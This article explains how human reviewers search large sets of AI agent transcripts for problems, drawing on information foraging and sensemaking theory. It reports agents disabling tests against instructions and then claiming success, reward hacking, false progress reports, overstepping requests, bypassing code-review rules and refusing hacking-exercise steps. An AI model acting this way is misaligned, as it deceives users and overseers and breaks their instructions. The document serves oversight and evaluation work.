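# How Human Reviewers Search Large Volumes of AI Agent Transcripts for Problems

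## Agent transcripts and why people read them

An AI agent is a language model that works in a loop. Given a task, it calls a tool such as a web browser or a command line, receives the result and picks the next call, until it judges the task done or reaches a limit. The software around the model usually keeps a full record of the run, called a transcript (also called a log, trace or trajectory). People read transcripts to see what an agent did to reach its answer, and especially to find problems such as cheating, false reports, unsafe actions and faulty tests. There is far more text than anyone can read, so what reviewers find depends a good deal on which transcripts they open, how long they spend on each and what they expect to see.

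### What a transcript contains

According to *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026), a transcript can contain the instructions and messages that go into the model, the messages and tool calls that come out (sometimes with the model's reasoning), tool results, and metadata such as timestamps and error codes. One tool call together with its result is an action.

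Here is an invented run, much shorter than a real one. A user has asked a coding agent to fix a billing program that misreads dates written with the day first, and has told it not to change the tests.

| Action | Tool call | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Open `dates.py` | 212 lines of code |
| 2 | Run all tests | 41 passed, 1 failed (`test_day_first`) |
| 3 | Edit `dates.py` to try the day-first format | File saved |
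| 4 | Run all tests | 41 passed, 1 failed (`test_day_first`) |
| 5 | Edit `test_dates.py` to skip `test_day_first` | File saved |
| 6 | Run all tests | 41 passed, 1 skipped |

The agent then sends a closing message: it has fixed the date bug and all tests pass.

The problem is action 5, where the agent switched off a test it could not get to pass, against an explicit instruction. It then reported success. Action 5 doesn't stand out because its result is the same "File saved" as the harmless edit two rows up. To see the violation, a reviewer needs to know the instruction about tests, which is at the very top of the transcript.

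In a real run, that instruction may be far up the transcript. *TraceLab* (2026), which measured coding-agent use, reports an average of more than nine user requests per session and about 11 tool calls per request, or roughly 100 tool calls per session. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions from open-source programmers, containing 2 million tool calls, or about 110 per session.

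Recorded reasoning helps reviewers. A line before action 5 such as "this test is probably outdated, skip it" would show the reviewer where to look and hint at why the agent took that action. But only a little over a third of the SWE-chat sessions include reasoning, and in the rest a reviewer has to work from the actions.

The transcript is also different from the state the agent leaves behind. Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* gives the example of an agent that ends its run by saying it has booked a flight. The flight is booked only if the database holds a reservation.

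### What reviewers look for, and who they are

Reward hacking means getting a high score by exploiting the scoring method instead of doing the task. For example, an agent might switch off a failing test, hard-code the expected output, or look up a leaked answer. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), describes agents that sometimes do this against instructions, even while mentioning those instructions in their reasoning.

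False reports of progress are a separate problem, because an agent can work honestly and still describe its work wrongly. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, a study by the AI research organisation Transluce, describes a severe case. An agent was supposed to interview a user about design decisions, but its question tool was broken and returned sixteen empty answers. Each time, the agent attributed a specific choice to the user in its reasoning, and it then wrote these choices into a file that other agents would treat as settled. The user later asked where the answers had come from.

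Agents also take actions nobody asked for. In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) used a language model to extract, from 20,574 real coding sessions, 16,118 episodes in which a user objected to something the agent had done. The agent broke an explicit constraint in 38% of these episodes, misreported its own work in 23%, and went beyond the request in 10%, for example by treating a question about the code as permission to change it. One episode can have several labels. These percentages cover only problems that users noticed and complained about, so they are a poor guide to the problems users missed.

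Refusals matter mostly to people who measure ability, because a refusal usually counts as a failure. In *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations*, the British government's AI Security Institute reports that one agent refused in 10% of its attempts at hacking exercises. The analysis draws on 6,390 transcripts from the institute's own tests.

Sometimes the fault lies outside the agent. On InterCode, a benchmark that evaluators use to gauge cyber risk, Transluce found that agents tried to use software packages that were missing from the test environment. Adding the packages raised the solve rate of OpenAI's GPT-4o from 68.6% to 78%.

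People read agent transcripts for different reasons. Evaluators, at government institutes and at non-profits such as METR, want to know whether a test result is meaningful. Safety staff at AI companies look for misbehaviour by their own agents, and developers want to know why something fails. METR (2025) collected 10,919 transcripts, mainly to gather examples of reward hacking and deliberate underperformance, and released 7,179 of them. Reviewers went through 2,690 runs by hand.

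Unlike most other readers, users mostly read while the run is still going on, so they can step in, and they often do. Baumann and colleagues found corrections, failure reports or interruptions in half of all turns. In the sessions that Tang and colleagues studied, only 9% of episodes reached a visible resolution, and in 91% of those the agent fixed the problem only after the user complained.

### Why a score cannot replace reading

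Most agent tests end in a pass or a fail, which doesn't show how the agent reached its result. In the invented run, a scorer that uses the project's own test file would record a pass. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) describes a checking procedure that traces where each value came from, because an agent that copies or invents the right value gets the same score as one that computed it.

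Scores can also be wrong in the other direction. In *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) examined τ-Bench Airline, a benchmark in which an agent handles a simulated airline customer while following a policy document. They used the scores to find suspicious tasks, such as those almost no agent could solve. They then had language models judge whether the grading was right, and checked each task by hand. Of the 50 tasks, 25 were faulty. Nine had "correct" answers that contradicted the policy, eight had ambiguous instructions, and eight had database or grading errors.

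With those tasks gone, the share that an agent solves on every one of five attempts rose from 20.8% to 40.0%, averaged over 13 agents. (A little arithmetic on those two figures suggests that agents solved the faulty tasks consistently less than 2% of the time, so half of the benchmark was measuring almost nothing.)

Anthropic reports an even larger correction. Its Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, which tests whether agents can reproduce research results. Then a researcher found, among other problems, that the grader was rejecting "96.12" because the expected answer was "96.124991…". After repairs the score was 95%, though part of the gain came from giving the model a less restrictive set-up.

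Even a correct score can leave out what a safety reviewer cares about. An agent that fails because of a typing error gets the same zero as one that fails because it deleted a whole branch of the code. On τ-Bench, GPT-4 Turbo and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash had roughly equal scores, but Kirgis and colleagues found that GPT-4 Turbo was about four times as likely as Gemini to give in to persistent customers and break the airline's policy.

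Better benchmarks would help, since a flaw like the rounding rule is easy to fix once someone finds it. But people still need to read transcripts to find such flaws, because nobody can list in advance every shortcut an agent will come up with.

Transcripts are worth reading even if only results matter and evaluators shouldn't dictate how an agent reaches them. Anthropic's guide advises developers to grade what an agent produced rather than the exact steps it took, because agents regularly find valid approaches that nobody planned for. In one flight-booking test, Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the policy and got the user a better deal than the test's designers had in mind, but the scorer marked it as a failure. That seems a good reason not to score the steps mechanically, but someone still had to look at them to discover that the agent had succeeded.

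### How much there is to read

Models process text in units called tokens. OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens* equates 100 tokens with about 75 English words, so a transcript of 100,000 tokens is about 75,000 words. Brysbaert's *How many words do we read per minute?* pooled 190 studies and found that adults silently read English non-fiction at an average of 238 words a minute, with most people between 175 and 300. At 240 words a minute, one such transcript takes about 5.2 hours to read, and 3,000 take about 15,600 hours. At 1,800 working hours a year, that is between eight and nine years for one person, with no time for notes or rereading.

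Real transcripts vary widely in length. The median in *Latent Programming Horizons in Coding Agents* (2026) is 36,000 tokens, which takes just under two hours to read. The runs in *3DCodeFactory* (2026), in which agents write programs for three-dimensional scenes, average about 1.09 million tokens and 414 tool calls. An average run would take 57 hours to read, and a single reader would need about 160 years to read all 5,045.

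These figures are accurate to within an order of magnitude at best. The token ratio and the reading speed both come from ordinary English prose, but transcripts are full of code, file listings and error messages, some of which a reviewer can skip at a glance and some of which take far longer to read than prose. Skimming is also slow. Brysbaert cites an older estimate of 650 words a minute for scanning a text to find particular words. Even at that speed, the 100,000-token transcript takes nearly two hours, and scanning works only if the reviewer already knows which words to look for. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, judged it infeasible to rely on people reading every transcript for cheating and used language models to help. Automated checks of this kind are called scanners.

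### Counting what a review finds

Three quantities describe how well a partial search has gone. Suppose a collection holds 5,000 transcripts, 100 of which contain a serious false report. Suppose also that a first pass, by a scanner or by a person reading closing messages, flags 200 transcripts for a closer look.

| | Problem present | Problem absent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 60 | 140 | 200 |
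| Not flagged | 40 | 4,760 | 4,800 |
| Total | 100 | 4,900 | 5,000 |

Prevalence is the share of the collection that contains the problem, here 100 of 5,000, or 2%. Recall is the share of those problems that the search found, 60 of 100, or 60%. Precision is the share of flagged transcripts that are real cases, 60 of 200, or 30%. Accuracy is nearly useless when problems are this rare. The search in the table classifies 96.4% of transcripts correctly, but a search that flagged nothing would classify 98% correctly.

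A reviewer can measure precision by reading the 200 flagged transcripts and counting the real problems. Recall is harder to measure because the 40 missed cases are among 4,800 transcripts that nobody has opened. Only one in 120 of these contains a missed case, so at five hours per transcript, a reviewer would need about 600 hours on average to find one. This is why it takes so long to follow Dubois and colleagues' advice to sample unflagged transcripts.

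How much recall matters depends on the purpose of the search. Kirgis and colleagues point out that for a rare and drastic event, such as an agent deleting a database, a handful of confirmed cases may be enough. Reviewers can then easily weed out false alarms by hand and should focus on not missing any cases. To support a claim about how behaviour affects success rates, they need to limit both false alarms and missed cases.

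A prevalence of 2% is realistic for serious cases. Transluce found that 1.8% of the SWE-chat sessions it examined contained severe overselling, meaning a seriously misleading account of how complete or well tested the work was. The rate was 0.1% in sessions from its own staff, so a rate from one collection may not carry over to another.

### Who decides what counts

The table assumes that someone knows which 100 transcripts contain the problem, which is often the hard part. *BenchShield* (2026), a study of cheating on agent benchmarks, notes that benchmarks differ on whether a failed exploit attempt counts as reward hacking, and on whether minor rule-bending does. Its labels therefore had to be adjudicated.

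Actions that look alike can deserve different verdicts depending on context. In one of Transluce's worked examples for its scanner, an agent runs a test suite, gets 256 passes with 8 tests left out, and reports exactly that. This counts as honest, although the result looks much like action 6 in the invented run. In another session, an agent kept bypassing the project's review rules to merge code while the user continued to give it work. The transcript doesn't show whether the user approved or hadn't noticed.

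Language models can apply a written definition at scale, but without one they tend to use their own. When Tang and colleagues inspected 100 episodes that their model had extracted, they found cases where it had flagged agents for not meeting its own standard of good behaviour, although the developer had expressed no dissatisfaction. They added a second automated check, which removed 46% of the extracted episodes.

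Human reviewers are not especially consistent. Two researchers on the same project independently labelled 100 episodes and agreed 78% of the time, but only 71% of the time on how severe the damage was. The model matched their reconciled labels 82% of the time, which is roughly in the human range. However, it could not decide what should count as a problem, and that decision greatly affects the reported rate. Transluce found overselling of any degree in 34.7% of SWE-chat sessions, about nineteen times the rate for severe cases.

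## Information foraging: choosing what to read and when to stop

A reviewer with 5,000 transcripts must repeatedly decide which one to open next and when to stop reading the current one. Information foraging theory treats both decisions as questions about how to spend time. Pirolli and Card proposed it in *Information Foraging in Information Access Environments* (1995), while working at Xerox PARC on software for browsing large document collections. Researchers still use the theory. In *Beyond the Click* (2026), for example, language models label people's search behaviour in foraging terms, such as following a scent.

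### Animals, food and documents

Biologists had developed mathematical models of how an animal should feed to gain the most energy for the time it spends. Pirolli and Card borrowed these models almost unchanged, replacing energy with useful information. They compare someone running a search to a wolf hunting prey, and someone who sets up a filter and lets documents arrive to a spider waiting at its web. A reviewer working through a folder of transcripts is like the wolf, while one who relies on a scanner to flag runs as they finish is like the spider.

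Food often comes in clumps, such as berries on bushes, with little in between. Biologists call these clumps patches. A forager's time therefore splits into time spent getting to patches and time spent in them, and the models are about the overall rate of gain:

R = total value gained / (time between patches + time within patches)

In *Information foraging*, Pirolli and Card (1999) assume that people will change their strategy or their surroundings to maximize this rate when they can. This doesn't require people to be perfectly rational. In their 1995 paper, they describe the optimum as something foragers may move towards if nothing else gets in the way, and they expect people with limited knowledge to settle for a good enough choice.

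In transcript review, a patch is usually one transcript. The time between patches is the time needed to pick the next transcript, load it and learn what the agent was supposed to do. Value is harder to define, but the simplest measure is the number of problems found. In *Information foraging theory*, a report for Canada's defence research agency, Bryant (2014) notes that a patch can be a web page, a website or a whole directory, depending on the level of analysis. Similarly, for a run with hundreds of tool calls, it may make more sense to treat each stretch of work as a patch.

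### Which transcripts are worth opening

The diet model describes how an animal chooses which kinds of food to eat. The profitability of each kind is the expected gain from one item divided by the time it takes to handle. The forager starts with the most profitable kind and adds the next one only if its profitability is at least as high as the overall rate of gain from the better kinds. Below that rate, the forager would gain more by spending the handling time looking for better food.

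Bryant retells an example from a book by Pirolli, in which a woman runs a small business by email. Each order earns her $10. One junk message in a hundred saves her $10, and every message takes a minute to read, so reading junk is worth an average of 10 cents a minute. When an order arrives every four hours, orders alone bring in about 4 cents a minute, so she should read the junk too. When orders arrive hourly, they bring in about 16 cents a minute, and she should delete the junk unread. The amount of junk doesn't affect either decision.

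The same reasoning applies to the earlier example of 5,000 transcripts, where a flagged transcript is 36 times as likely as an unflagged one to contain a serious false report (30% against 0.83%). If all transcripts take equally long to check, a reviewer who wants to find problems at the highest rate should read only flagged ones until none are left, even though the unflagged pile is 24 times as large and holds 40% of the problems.

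The evidence for the diet model is fairly modest. In *Computational Models of Information Scent-Following in a Very Large Browsable Text Collection*, Pirolli (1997) tested it against records of people trying to find as many documents as they could on a given topic in a collection of 742,833. They used Scatter/Gather, a browser that sorts documents into clusters and shows a short summary of each cluster. Experts had identified 865 relevant documents for easy topics and 56 for hard ones. Users selected more clusters when the topic was easy, as the model predicts, and the predicted number of clusters was within about 25% of the number they selected. Pirolli calls this version of the model coarse, and it covers only the first choice of clusters.

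### Information scent

To rank items by profitability, a forager has to guess what is in them before opening them. Information scent is the theory's name for the cues people use to guess. These cues can be very sparse. Pirolli points out that Scatter/Gather often had four lines of text to represent 100,000 documents. A reviewer choosing between transcripts might have the task name, score, run length, error count, the agent's closing message and perhaps a scanner's flag.

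Fu and Pirolli (2007), in *SNIF-ACT*, turned scent into something a computer can calculate. For a link on a web page, they add up the following over every pair of a word j in the link and a word i in the reader's goal:

scent = sum of (W_j × S_ji)

S_ji is the strength of association between the two words, estimated from how often they occur near each other in a large body of text. W_j is the attention the reader gives to word j. It shrinks as links get longer, so words beyond about the twentieth add almost nothing. In their example, someone who wants medical treatments for cancer sees a link with the words "cell", "patient", "dose" and "beam". None of these words is in the goal, but "patient" often appears near "medical", so it adds to the scent.

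Fu and Pirolli first compared this measure with detailed records of eight people working on two web searches. It matched both the links they chose and when they left a site, and it did better than a model based only on a link's position on the page. Because position also mattered, their second version evaluates the links in order and can select one that is good enough without evaluating the rest. It fitted data from 74 users better than either scent or position alone. If reviewers treat a list of transcripts in the same way, they will open a moderately suspicious transcript near the top before a very suspicious one further down.

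Scent depends on the goal. In the invented run from the first section, the file name `test_dates.py` in action 5 is a strong cue for someone looking for tampered tests, but means little to someone looking for leaked passwords. Scent also has to be fairly accurate. Bryant reproduces a calculation by Pirolli of how many web pages a person must view to reach one that lies several links away. That number hardly grows with distance as long as cues are misleading no more than about 10% of the time, but above that rate it climbs steeply. A reviewer who goes from a batch to a transcript, then to a stretch of work and finally to a single action also makes a chain of guesses.

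### When to stop reading

Suppose it takes b minutes to reach the next transcript, and g(t) is the expected number of problems found after reading a transcript for t minutes. If all transcripts look alike from the outside and there is an endless supply, a reviewer who spends t minutes on each finds problems at the rate

R(t) = g(t) / (b + t)

At the best reading time, the slope of R is zero. Differentiating gives g'(t)(b + t) − g(t) = 0, or

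g'(t) = g(t) / (b + t)

The left side is the rate at which the current transcript is yielding problems, and the right side is the average rate for the whole job, including switching time. The reviewer should leave the current transcript when its rate has dropped to that average. Pirolli and Card took this rule, the marginal value theorem, from the biologist Eric Charnov, who published it in 1976.

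Here is an example with invented numbers. Let

g(t) = p(1 − e^(−t/10))

where p is the chance that a transcript contains a problem, and the part in brackets is the chance that the reader has noticed it after t minutes, if it is there. On average, noticing takes ten minutes. Putting this into the rule gives

(p/10) e^(−t/10) (b + t) = p(1 − e^(−t/10))

and, after cancelling p and rearranging,

b + t = 10(e^(t/10) − 1)

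With b = 2, the solution is about 5.7 minutes, which gives the reader a 44% chance of seeing a problem that is there. With b = 10, the solution is about 11.5 minutes and the chance is 68%.

Because p cancels, how common problems are doesn't affect how long a reviewer should read each transcript. When problems are more common, they are also more common in the next transcript, so the expected benefits of staying and leaving rise by the same factor. This no longer holds if the reviewer can tell which transcripts are more likely to contain a problem. Under the same assumptions, the reviewer should spend about seven more minutes on a transcript that is twice as likely as another to contain one.

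When a reviewer can switch between transcripts faster, the best amount of time to spend reading each one is shorter. The table shows the effect over 100 hours of work if 2% of transcripts contain a problem. The last row is for a reviewer who switches quickly and also notices problems twice as fast, perhaps because the software puts the most suspicious actions first.

| Minutes to reach next transcript | Average minutes to notice a problem | Best reading time | Chance of noticing a problem that is there | Problems found | Problems missed in opened transcripts |
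|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 11.5 min | 68% | 3.8 | 1.8 |
| 2 | 10 | 5.7 min | 44% | 6.8 | 8.8 |
| 2 | 5 | 3.9 min | 54% | 11.0 | 9.3 |

Cutting the switching time from ten minutes to two nearly doubles the problems found, but the reviewer also misses almost five times as many in transcripts that now count as read. Better ordering within a transcript also shortens the best time to spend reading it, but raises the chance of noticing a problem.

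These results follow from the model and its invented numbers, are not findings about reviewers, and depend heavily on the shape of g. Pirolli and Card show that a reader's gain rises in a straight line when relevant and irrelevant titles are mixed at random, and that returns diminish only when the most promising titles come first. Similarly, if someone reads a transcript from top to bottom and the problem is equally likely to be anywhere, the last page is worth as much as the first. The time spent opening the transcript is spread over more reading as they continue, so the rate of gain keeps rising until the end, and the best policy is to finish every transcript opened. Stopping early makes sense only for a reader who can get to the suspicious parts first.

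### Whether people leave at the right time

Animals often behave roughly as the rule predicts. *Grocery Shopping Under Simplified Marginal Value Theorem Predictions* cites an experiment in which great tits fed from artificial trees. The longer it took them to travel between trees, the longer they stayed in each.

People do something similar in computer games. Scholey, Apps and Humphries (2026), in *Stochastic choice drives variability in patch foraging decisions in humans and rats*, reanalysed data from 39 people who collected milk and 29 who collected berries, from patches whose yield fell exponentially. Both groups stayed longer in patches with a high starting yield, and longer in a given patch when the surroundings were poor. But they stayed longer than the optimum, and even in identical conditions the standard deviation of one person's leaving times was typically 20 to 50% of their average.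 A reviewer who varied that much and averaged six minutes per transcript could easily leave one after four minutes and a very similar one after eight.

Reading resembles auditing more than collecting milk does. Bryant describes Duggan and Payne's work on skim reading, in which people read a section until the rate of useful information drops below some threshold, then jump to the next. The method works well only if sections differ in value and the start of each section is a good guide to the rest. In transcripts, the start is often a poor guide. The first four actions of the invented run are ordinary debugging, and a skimmer who moved on then would miss the skipped test.

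Another reason to be careful with these experiments is that the milk collectors could watch a bucket fill up on the screen, so they knew how much they were getting. A reviewer who has read for six minutes and found nothing doesn't know whether the transcript is clean or whether they have already missed the problem.

### Where auditing differs from foraging

The stopping rule maximises finds per hour, which makes sense if the supply of transcripts is endless and every problem is equally useful to find. That might be true for a team gathering examples of reward hacking. The rule doesn't suit evaluators who have to vouch for one particular set of runs, because they need to find as many of the problems in that set as possible.

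Suppose a reviewer has 100 transcripts, 20 hours and the numbers from the second row of the table. If the reviewer leaves each transcript after 5.7 minutes, the job takes about 13 hours, leaving seven unused, and expected recall is 44%. Using the full 20 hours allows ten minutes of reading per transcript and raises expected recall to 63%. Reaching 90% takes 23 minutes of reading per transcript and about 42 hours in total.

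In *Human foraging strategies flexibly adapt to resource distribution and time constraints*, Simonelli, Nuzzi and colleagues (2025) had 34 people play a video game in which they steered an astronaut around four areas, each with five boxes of coins. Players had 25 or 50 seconds to collect as many coins as possible. Charnov's theorem assumes unlimited time, so the researchers could not use it directly and instead calculated the best strategy from a tree of all possible moves. That strategy is to empty a rich area completely when there is plenty of time, and to take only one box from a poor area when time is short. The players stayed too long in poor areas and left rich ones too early. If reviewers share this habit, they will spend too long on unpromising transcripts and too little time on the ones that deserve a thorough reading.

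Foraging theory can account for a deadline. Pirolli and Card's paper has a third model with a time limit, in which the best strategy is to narrow down the clusters at first and start collecting documents later. They also recognise that some foragers care more about avoiding a bad outcome than about a high average. Human hunters go out in groups when finds are unpredictable, accepting a lower average yield to reduce the risk of several days without food. The market analysts Pirolli and Card observed shared references for a similar reason, so that nobody would miss an important publication. Foraging in a group to reduce risk seems a better model for an audit than foraging alone.

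The diet model works less well for recall. A reviewer who reads the 200 flagged transcripts for 5.7 minutes each needs about 26 hours and finds about 26 of the 60 problems. A flagged transcript still has a 19% chance of containing a problem after a first reading finds nothing, compared with 0.83% for an unflagged one. To keep finding problems at a high rate, the reviewer should therefore reread the flagged pile several times before opening any unflagged transcripts. This calculation assumes that a second reading is as good as the first, but someone who failed to recognise a problem once may well fail again. A review that needs high recall, or just an estimate of it, has to set aside time for unflagged transcripts, even though that time is wasted under the diet model.

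Rare problems also make it hard to learn when to stop. In experiments that Bryant summarises, Payne, Duggan and Neth found that people followed a rule in which their patience runs down steadily, each success restores a little of it, and they leave when it runs out. At a prevalence of 2% and a 44% chance of noticing each problem, a reviewer finds one problem in about 115 transcripts, or one every 15 hours. With so few successes, a reviewer following this rule leaves every transcript after about the same time, which depends on the patience they started with. Reviewers also don't find out about the problems they missed, so experience alone is unlikely to bring anyone close to the best reading time.

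A stopping rule that counts only finds also ignores what reviewers learn from transcripts in which they find nothing. If 2% of transcripts contain a problem and a reviewer reads a transcript for 5.7 minutes without noticing one, the chance that it contains a problem falls to 1.1%. Someone who thoroughly reads 150 randomly chosen transcripts and finds nothing can be about 95% confident that the prevalence is below 2%, which may be all an evaluator needs to know to decide whether to publish a score.

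In principle, the theory can account for the value of a clean transcript. In Bryant's account, Pirolli defines the value of information as the improvement in the outcome of the larger task, minus the cost of getting the information. If someone finds a product for less on a price comparison site, the value is the money saved minus the cost of looking. By that definition, a clean transcript is valuable whenever it could change a decision. But g(t) is then no longer a simple count, and the reviewer has to know what the decision is.

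The most serious difference, at least for safety reviews, is that the agent writes much of the scent that reviewers follow. Fu and Pirolli's measure reflects how words occur together in ordinary text, so a message saying that all tests pass will look like a sign of a clean run. In the invented run that message was misleading, and a reviewer who chose what to read by closing messages would have put the transcript near the bottom of the list. Even an accurate summary usually covers only a small part of what an agent did.

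A cue that is wrong because of the problem itself, such as an agent's false report, keeps the reviewer away from that kind of problem. This is worse than a cue that is wrong at random, which wastes time but still lets the reviewer get to most of the problems eventually. Cues that the agent doesn't write, such as the list of files changed or the state of the database after the run, are safer. Choosing some transcripts at random also helps, because the choice doesn't depend on any cue.

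Summaries written by a language model may cause a related difficulty. In *Revisiting Human Information Foraging*, Srinivasa Ragavan and Alipour (2024) use a thought experiment to consider how the theory might apply to chatbots. They hypothesize that a chatbot's user will find it hard to judge whether to keep reading or look elsewhere, because the user gets one answer and can't see the alternatives that a page of search results would show. This hypothesis would apply equally to a reviewer who asks a language model what went wrong in a batch of runs and gets back a single account. Srinivasa Ragavan and Alipour also suggest that users may treat a whole chat as one long patch, since it has no clear internal boundaries. A transcript is probably easier to handle in this respect, because each tool call marks a place to stop or skip ahead.

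The two authors also mention earlier research on people who use screen readers, which found that they did not follow scent and perhaps did not weigh effort against value. They conclude that researchers need to test the theory again in each new setting. Researchers have barely begun to do this for the records of AI agents, though one study has used foraging theory to analyse how people judge a StarCraft-playing agent from its replays.

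### A proposal for intelligence analysts

Bryant's plan for using the theory in military intelligence is the closest existing plan for this kind of work. Intelligence analysts have far more material than they can read, very little time, and opponents who may be trying to deceive them. They rarely find out how well they did, because the outcome becomes known only long afterwards. Bryant reports a widespread belief that analysts spend most of their time collecting material and too little thinking about it, but adds that there is no firm estimate.

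Under Bryant's plan, researchers would first map all the sources analysts could use, including those they currently ignore, and describe how analysts search. The researchers would then work out the best strategy for those sources, compare it with what analysts do, and design training and software to close the gap. The software could, for instance, record how long an analyst takes to switch between sources, how long each visit lasts and how relevant the results are. It could also show more informative snippets, chosen to fit the analyst's current goal. The report is a research proposal and contains no trial with analysts.

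Transcript reviewers could try the first part with little effort. A transcript viewer can record the switching time b and the reading time t automatically. To estimate g, a team could give its reviewers some transcripts with known problems and measure how long the reviewers take to notice the problems. These measurements would replace the invented ten minutes with a real figure and show whether returns diminish at all.

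Bryant sees the main obstacle as the lack of an agreed measure of value. Biologists can't directly observe reproductive success, which is what matters in evolution, but they can use calories as a reasonable substitute, whereas information has no such unit. Under NATO and US Army procedures, analysts rate the reliability of a source and the truth of its content on separate six-point scales. Hammell and colleagues built a system that combines these ratings with a three-level rating of timeliness into a single number, but the inputs are still analysts' judgements.

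The measure that transcript reviewers choose can determine what they read. If they count every case of overselling that Transluce found equally, the best diet contains many trivial exaggerations, but most of those sessions aren't worth opening if only the much rarer severe cases count.

An item's value can also change while someone is reading because, as Bryant notes, relevance depends on the analyst's changing picture of the situation. The test edit in the invented run, for instance, becomes important only when the reader learns of the user's instruction. Bryant therefore describes analysis as two connected loops. In one, analysts search for material and extract what they need. In the other, they form and test explanations, which determine what they search for next.

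## Sensemaking: turning scattered clues into a finding

The idea that analysis consists of two connected loops goes back to a model of intelligence work that Pirolli and Card published in 2005. Foraging theory covers the loop in which a reader looks for material. Pirolli and Card drew on sensemaking, an older idea from Xerox PARC, for the loop in which the reader works out what the material means.

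### Finding a form for the data

Pirolli and Card had helped to set out that idea twelve years earlier in *The Cost Structure of Sensemaking* (Russell, Stefik and colleagues, 1993). The paper describes sensemaking as searching for a good way to represent a body of data and putting the data into that form. The representation might be a table, a diagram or a form with slots to fill in.

Their main example is a Xerox team that began designing a training course on laser printers in 1989. The course had to cover 21 kinds of printer, each with 300 to 6,000 pages of manuals and other documents. A lead group designed forms for describing a printer, and three other groups spent five months filling them in. A program then grouped similar entries to show which concepts the printers had in common.

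The forms went through four versions. The first had no slots for components or ways of failing, so printers that worked differently could look alike on the form. The second had more slots but couldn't describe parts within parts. The third could, but it didn't clearly distinguish subsystems from components, and two people could reasonably describe the same printer in different ways. The fourth version fixed this.

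Russell and colleagues found the same pattern in all their case studies. People look for a representation, fill it in and run into residue, the paper's term for data that don't fit, missing data, and parts of the representation that nobody uses. When there is too much residue, they add a category, split one or merge two, and carry on. For transcript reviewers, the representation is often a spreadsheet with one row per run. Residue would then be a run that fits none of the labels, a column they can't fill in, or a label they never use.

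The paper divides the cost of a project into four parts:

total cost = finding a representation + finding the data + encoding the data + doing the final task

In the printer project, extracting and encoding the data took more than 75% of the time, so changing the representation late means redoing a lot of work. Suppose reviewers spend ten minutes labeling each transcript and discover after 150 that they need another category. Going back through those 150 would take 25 hours. If they had discovered this in a trial on 20 transcripts, relabeling would have taken a little over three hours at most. The Xerox lead group spent two months designing its forms and trying them out before the other groups started, which seems short next to five months of work by three groups.

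Reviewers can use the same accounting to decide when to automate. Russell and colleagues compare a manual method, which produces results at once, with a computer-based one, which is slow to set up but faster afterwards. The computer is worth using only if the deadline falls after the computer-based method has caught up. In a hypothetical example, a scanner takes 40 hours to build and check, then cuts the reviewer's time per transcript from ten minutes to half a minute. It catches up with manual review after about 42 hours, when either method would have covered about 250 transcripts. This assumes that the scanner is as accurate as a human reader.

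In a longer draft of the paper, Russell and Stefik (1993) add that when software helps only with retrieval, people do most of the remaining work elsewhere, such as on paper, and become less efficient. Reviewers who read in a transcript viewer and keep their notes in a separate spreadsheet probably have the same problem.

The evidence for this is a handful of case studies that the researchers interpreted themselves, several in retrospect. The material was also easier to work with than agent transcripts. A printer manual can be incomplete or badly organised, but a transcript can also contain the agent's false reports of what it did.

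### From a pile of documents to a case

The 2005 model breaks the work into smaller steps. *Assisting People to Become Independent Learners in the Analysis of Intelligence* (Pirolli, 2006) describes it as a rough picture of how material moves through an analyst's work. Later steps take more effort and leave the material more structured. The right-hand column below applies the model to the invented run in which an agent switched off a failing test.

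| Step | What it produces | In a transcript review |
|---|---|---|
| Search and filter | A "shoebox" of material that might matter | Runs in which the agent edited a test file |
| Read and extract | An evidence file of short extracts | The edit that skips the test, the user's instruction, the closing message |
| Organise | A schema, meaning a structure for the evidence | A table of whether the user had forbidden each edit and whether the agent mentioned it |
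| Build a case | A hypothesis with its evidence | Agents disable tests after several failed fixes, then leave this out of their reports |
| Tell the story | A presentation | A report to the people who run the benchmark |

Searching, filtering, reading and extracting make up the foraging loop. Organising the evidence, building a case and presenting it make up the sensemaking loop.

Analysts move down the table from data to a theory, and back up it when they have a theory and need data to check it. For example, a reviewer who suspects that agents disable tests only after several failed fixes has to count the failed fixes in each run. If nobody recorded them the first time, the reviewer must return to the transcripts and may need to search for new ones. According to Pirolli, analysts mix the two directions as opportunities arise.

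Pirolli's report includes interviews with ten military intelligence analysts, who had about ten years' experience on average. They described constant pressure not to miss anything in a stream of data that was about 90% irrelevant. They tended to discount things they hadn't expected and gave more weight to the kinds of data they understood, which they admitted could lead them to wrong conclusions. One analyst had six weeks to assess whether the president of the Philippines would lose office and whether there would be a coup. He knew nothing about the subject, so he started with travel books.

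From these interviews and related studies, the researchers identified two places where tools could help. In the foraging loop, tools should help analysts get through more useful material per hour. In the sensemaking loop, they should reduce confirmation bias, the habit of favouring evidence for what one already believes. Software could do this by keeping several explanations visible and prompting analysts to try to disprove them, as in analysis of competing hypotheses. Dividing the reading among several people should also widen coverage, although Pirolli notes that groups meeting face to face tend to concentrate on the evidence and hypotheses that members already share.

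Many tools for transcript review, such as search, summaries and scanners, help mainly with the foraging loop, which is understandable when a few reviewers have thousands of transcripts to cover. But a reviewer with the wrong explanation in mind can use a faster search to collect more support for it.

### The low scores on Cybench

The running example in Dubois and colleagues' guide is a real investigation. They were testing agents on Cybench, a set of 40 hacking exercises in which an agent has to find a hidden string of text. The agents scored lower than the researchers expected, and tight limits were an unlikely reason. Each agent had a command line, up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt and no limit on the number of answers it could submit.

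They read a small number of transcripts. In several low-scoring runs, the agent had refused to carry out a key step, often calling it "too dangerous", or had stopped halfway through. The scores didn't show this because a refusal fits the category "failed", so there was no residue in the 1993 paper's terms. The researchers read the transcripts only because the overall result surprised them, and they might not have done so if they had expected these agents to be bad at hacking.

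The researchers now had a hypothesis, so they checked how common refusals were in the data. They built a scanner that searched the agents' messages for "dangerous", "not able" and "sorry", and it found a few cases. They read further and found that agents refused in many different ways, especially across model generations, and that some clear refusals contained no obvious keyword. Someone has to read unflagged transcripts to find refusals like these. A team that had read only the flagged ones could easily have concluded that refusals were rare.

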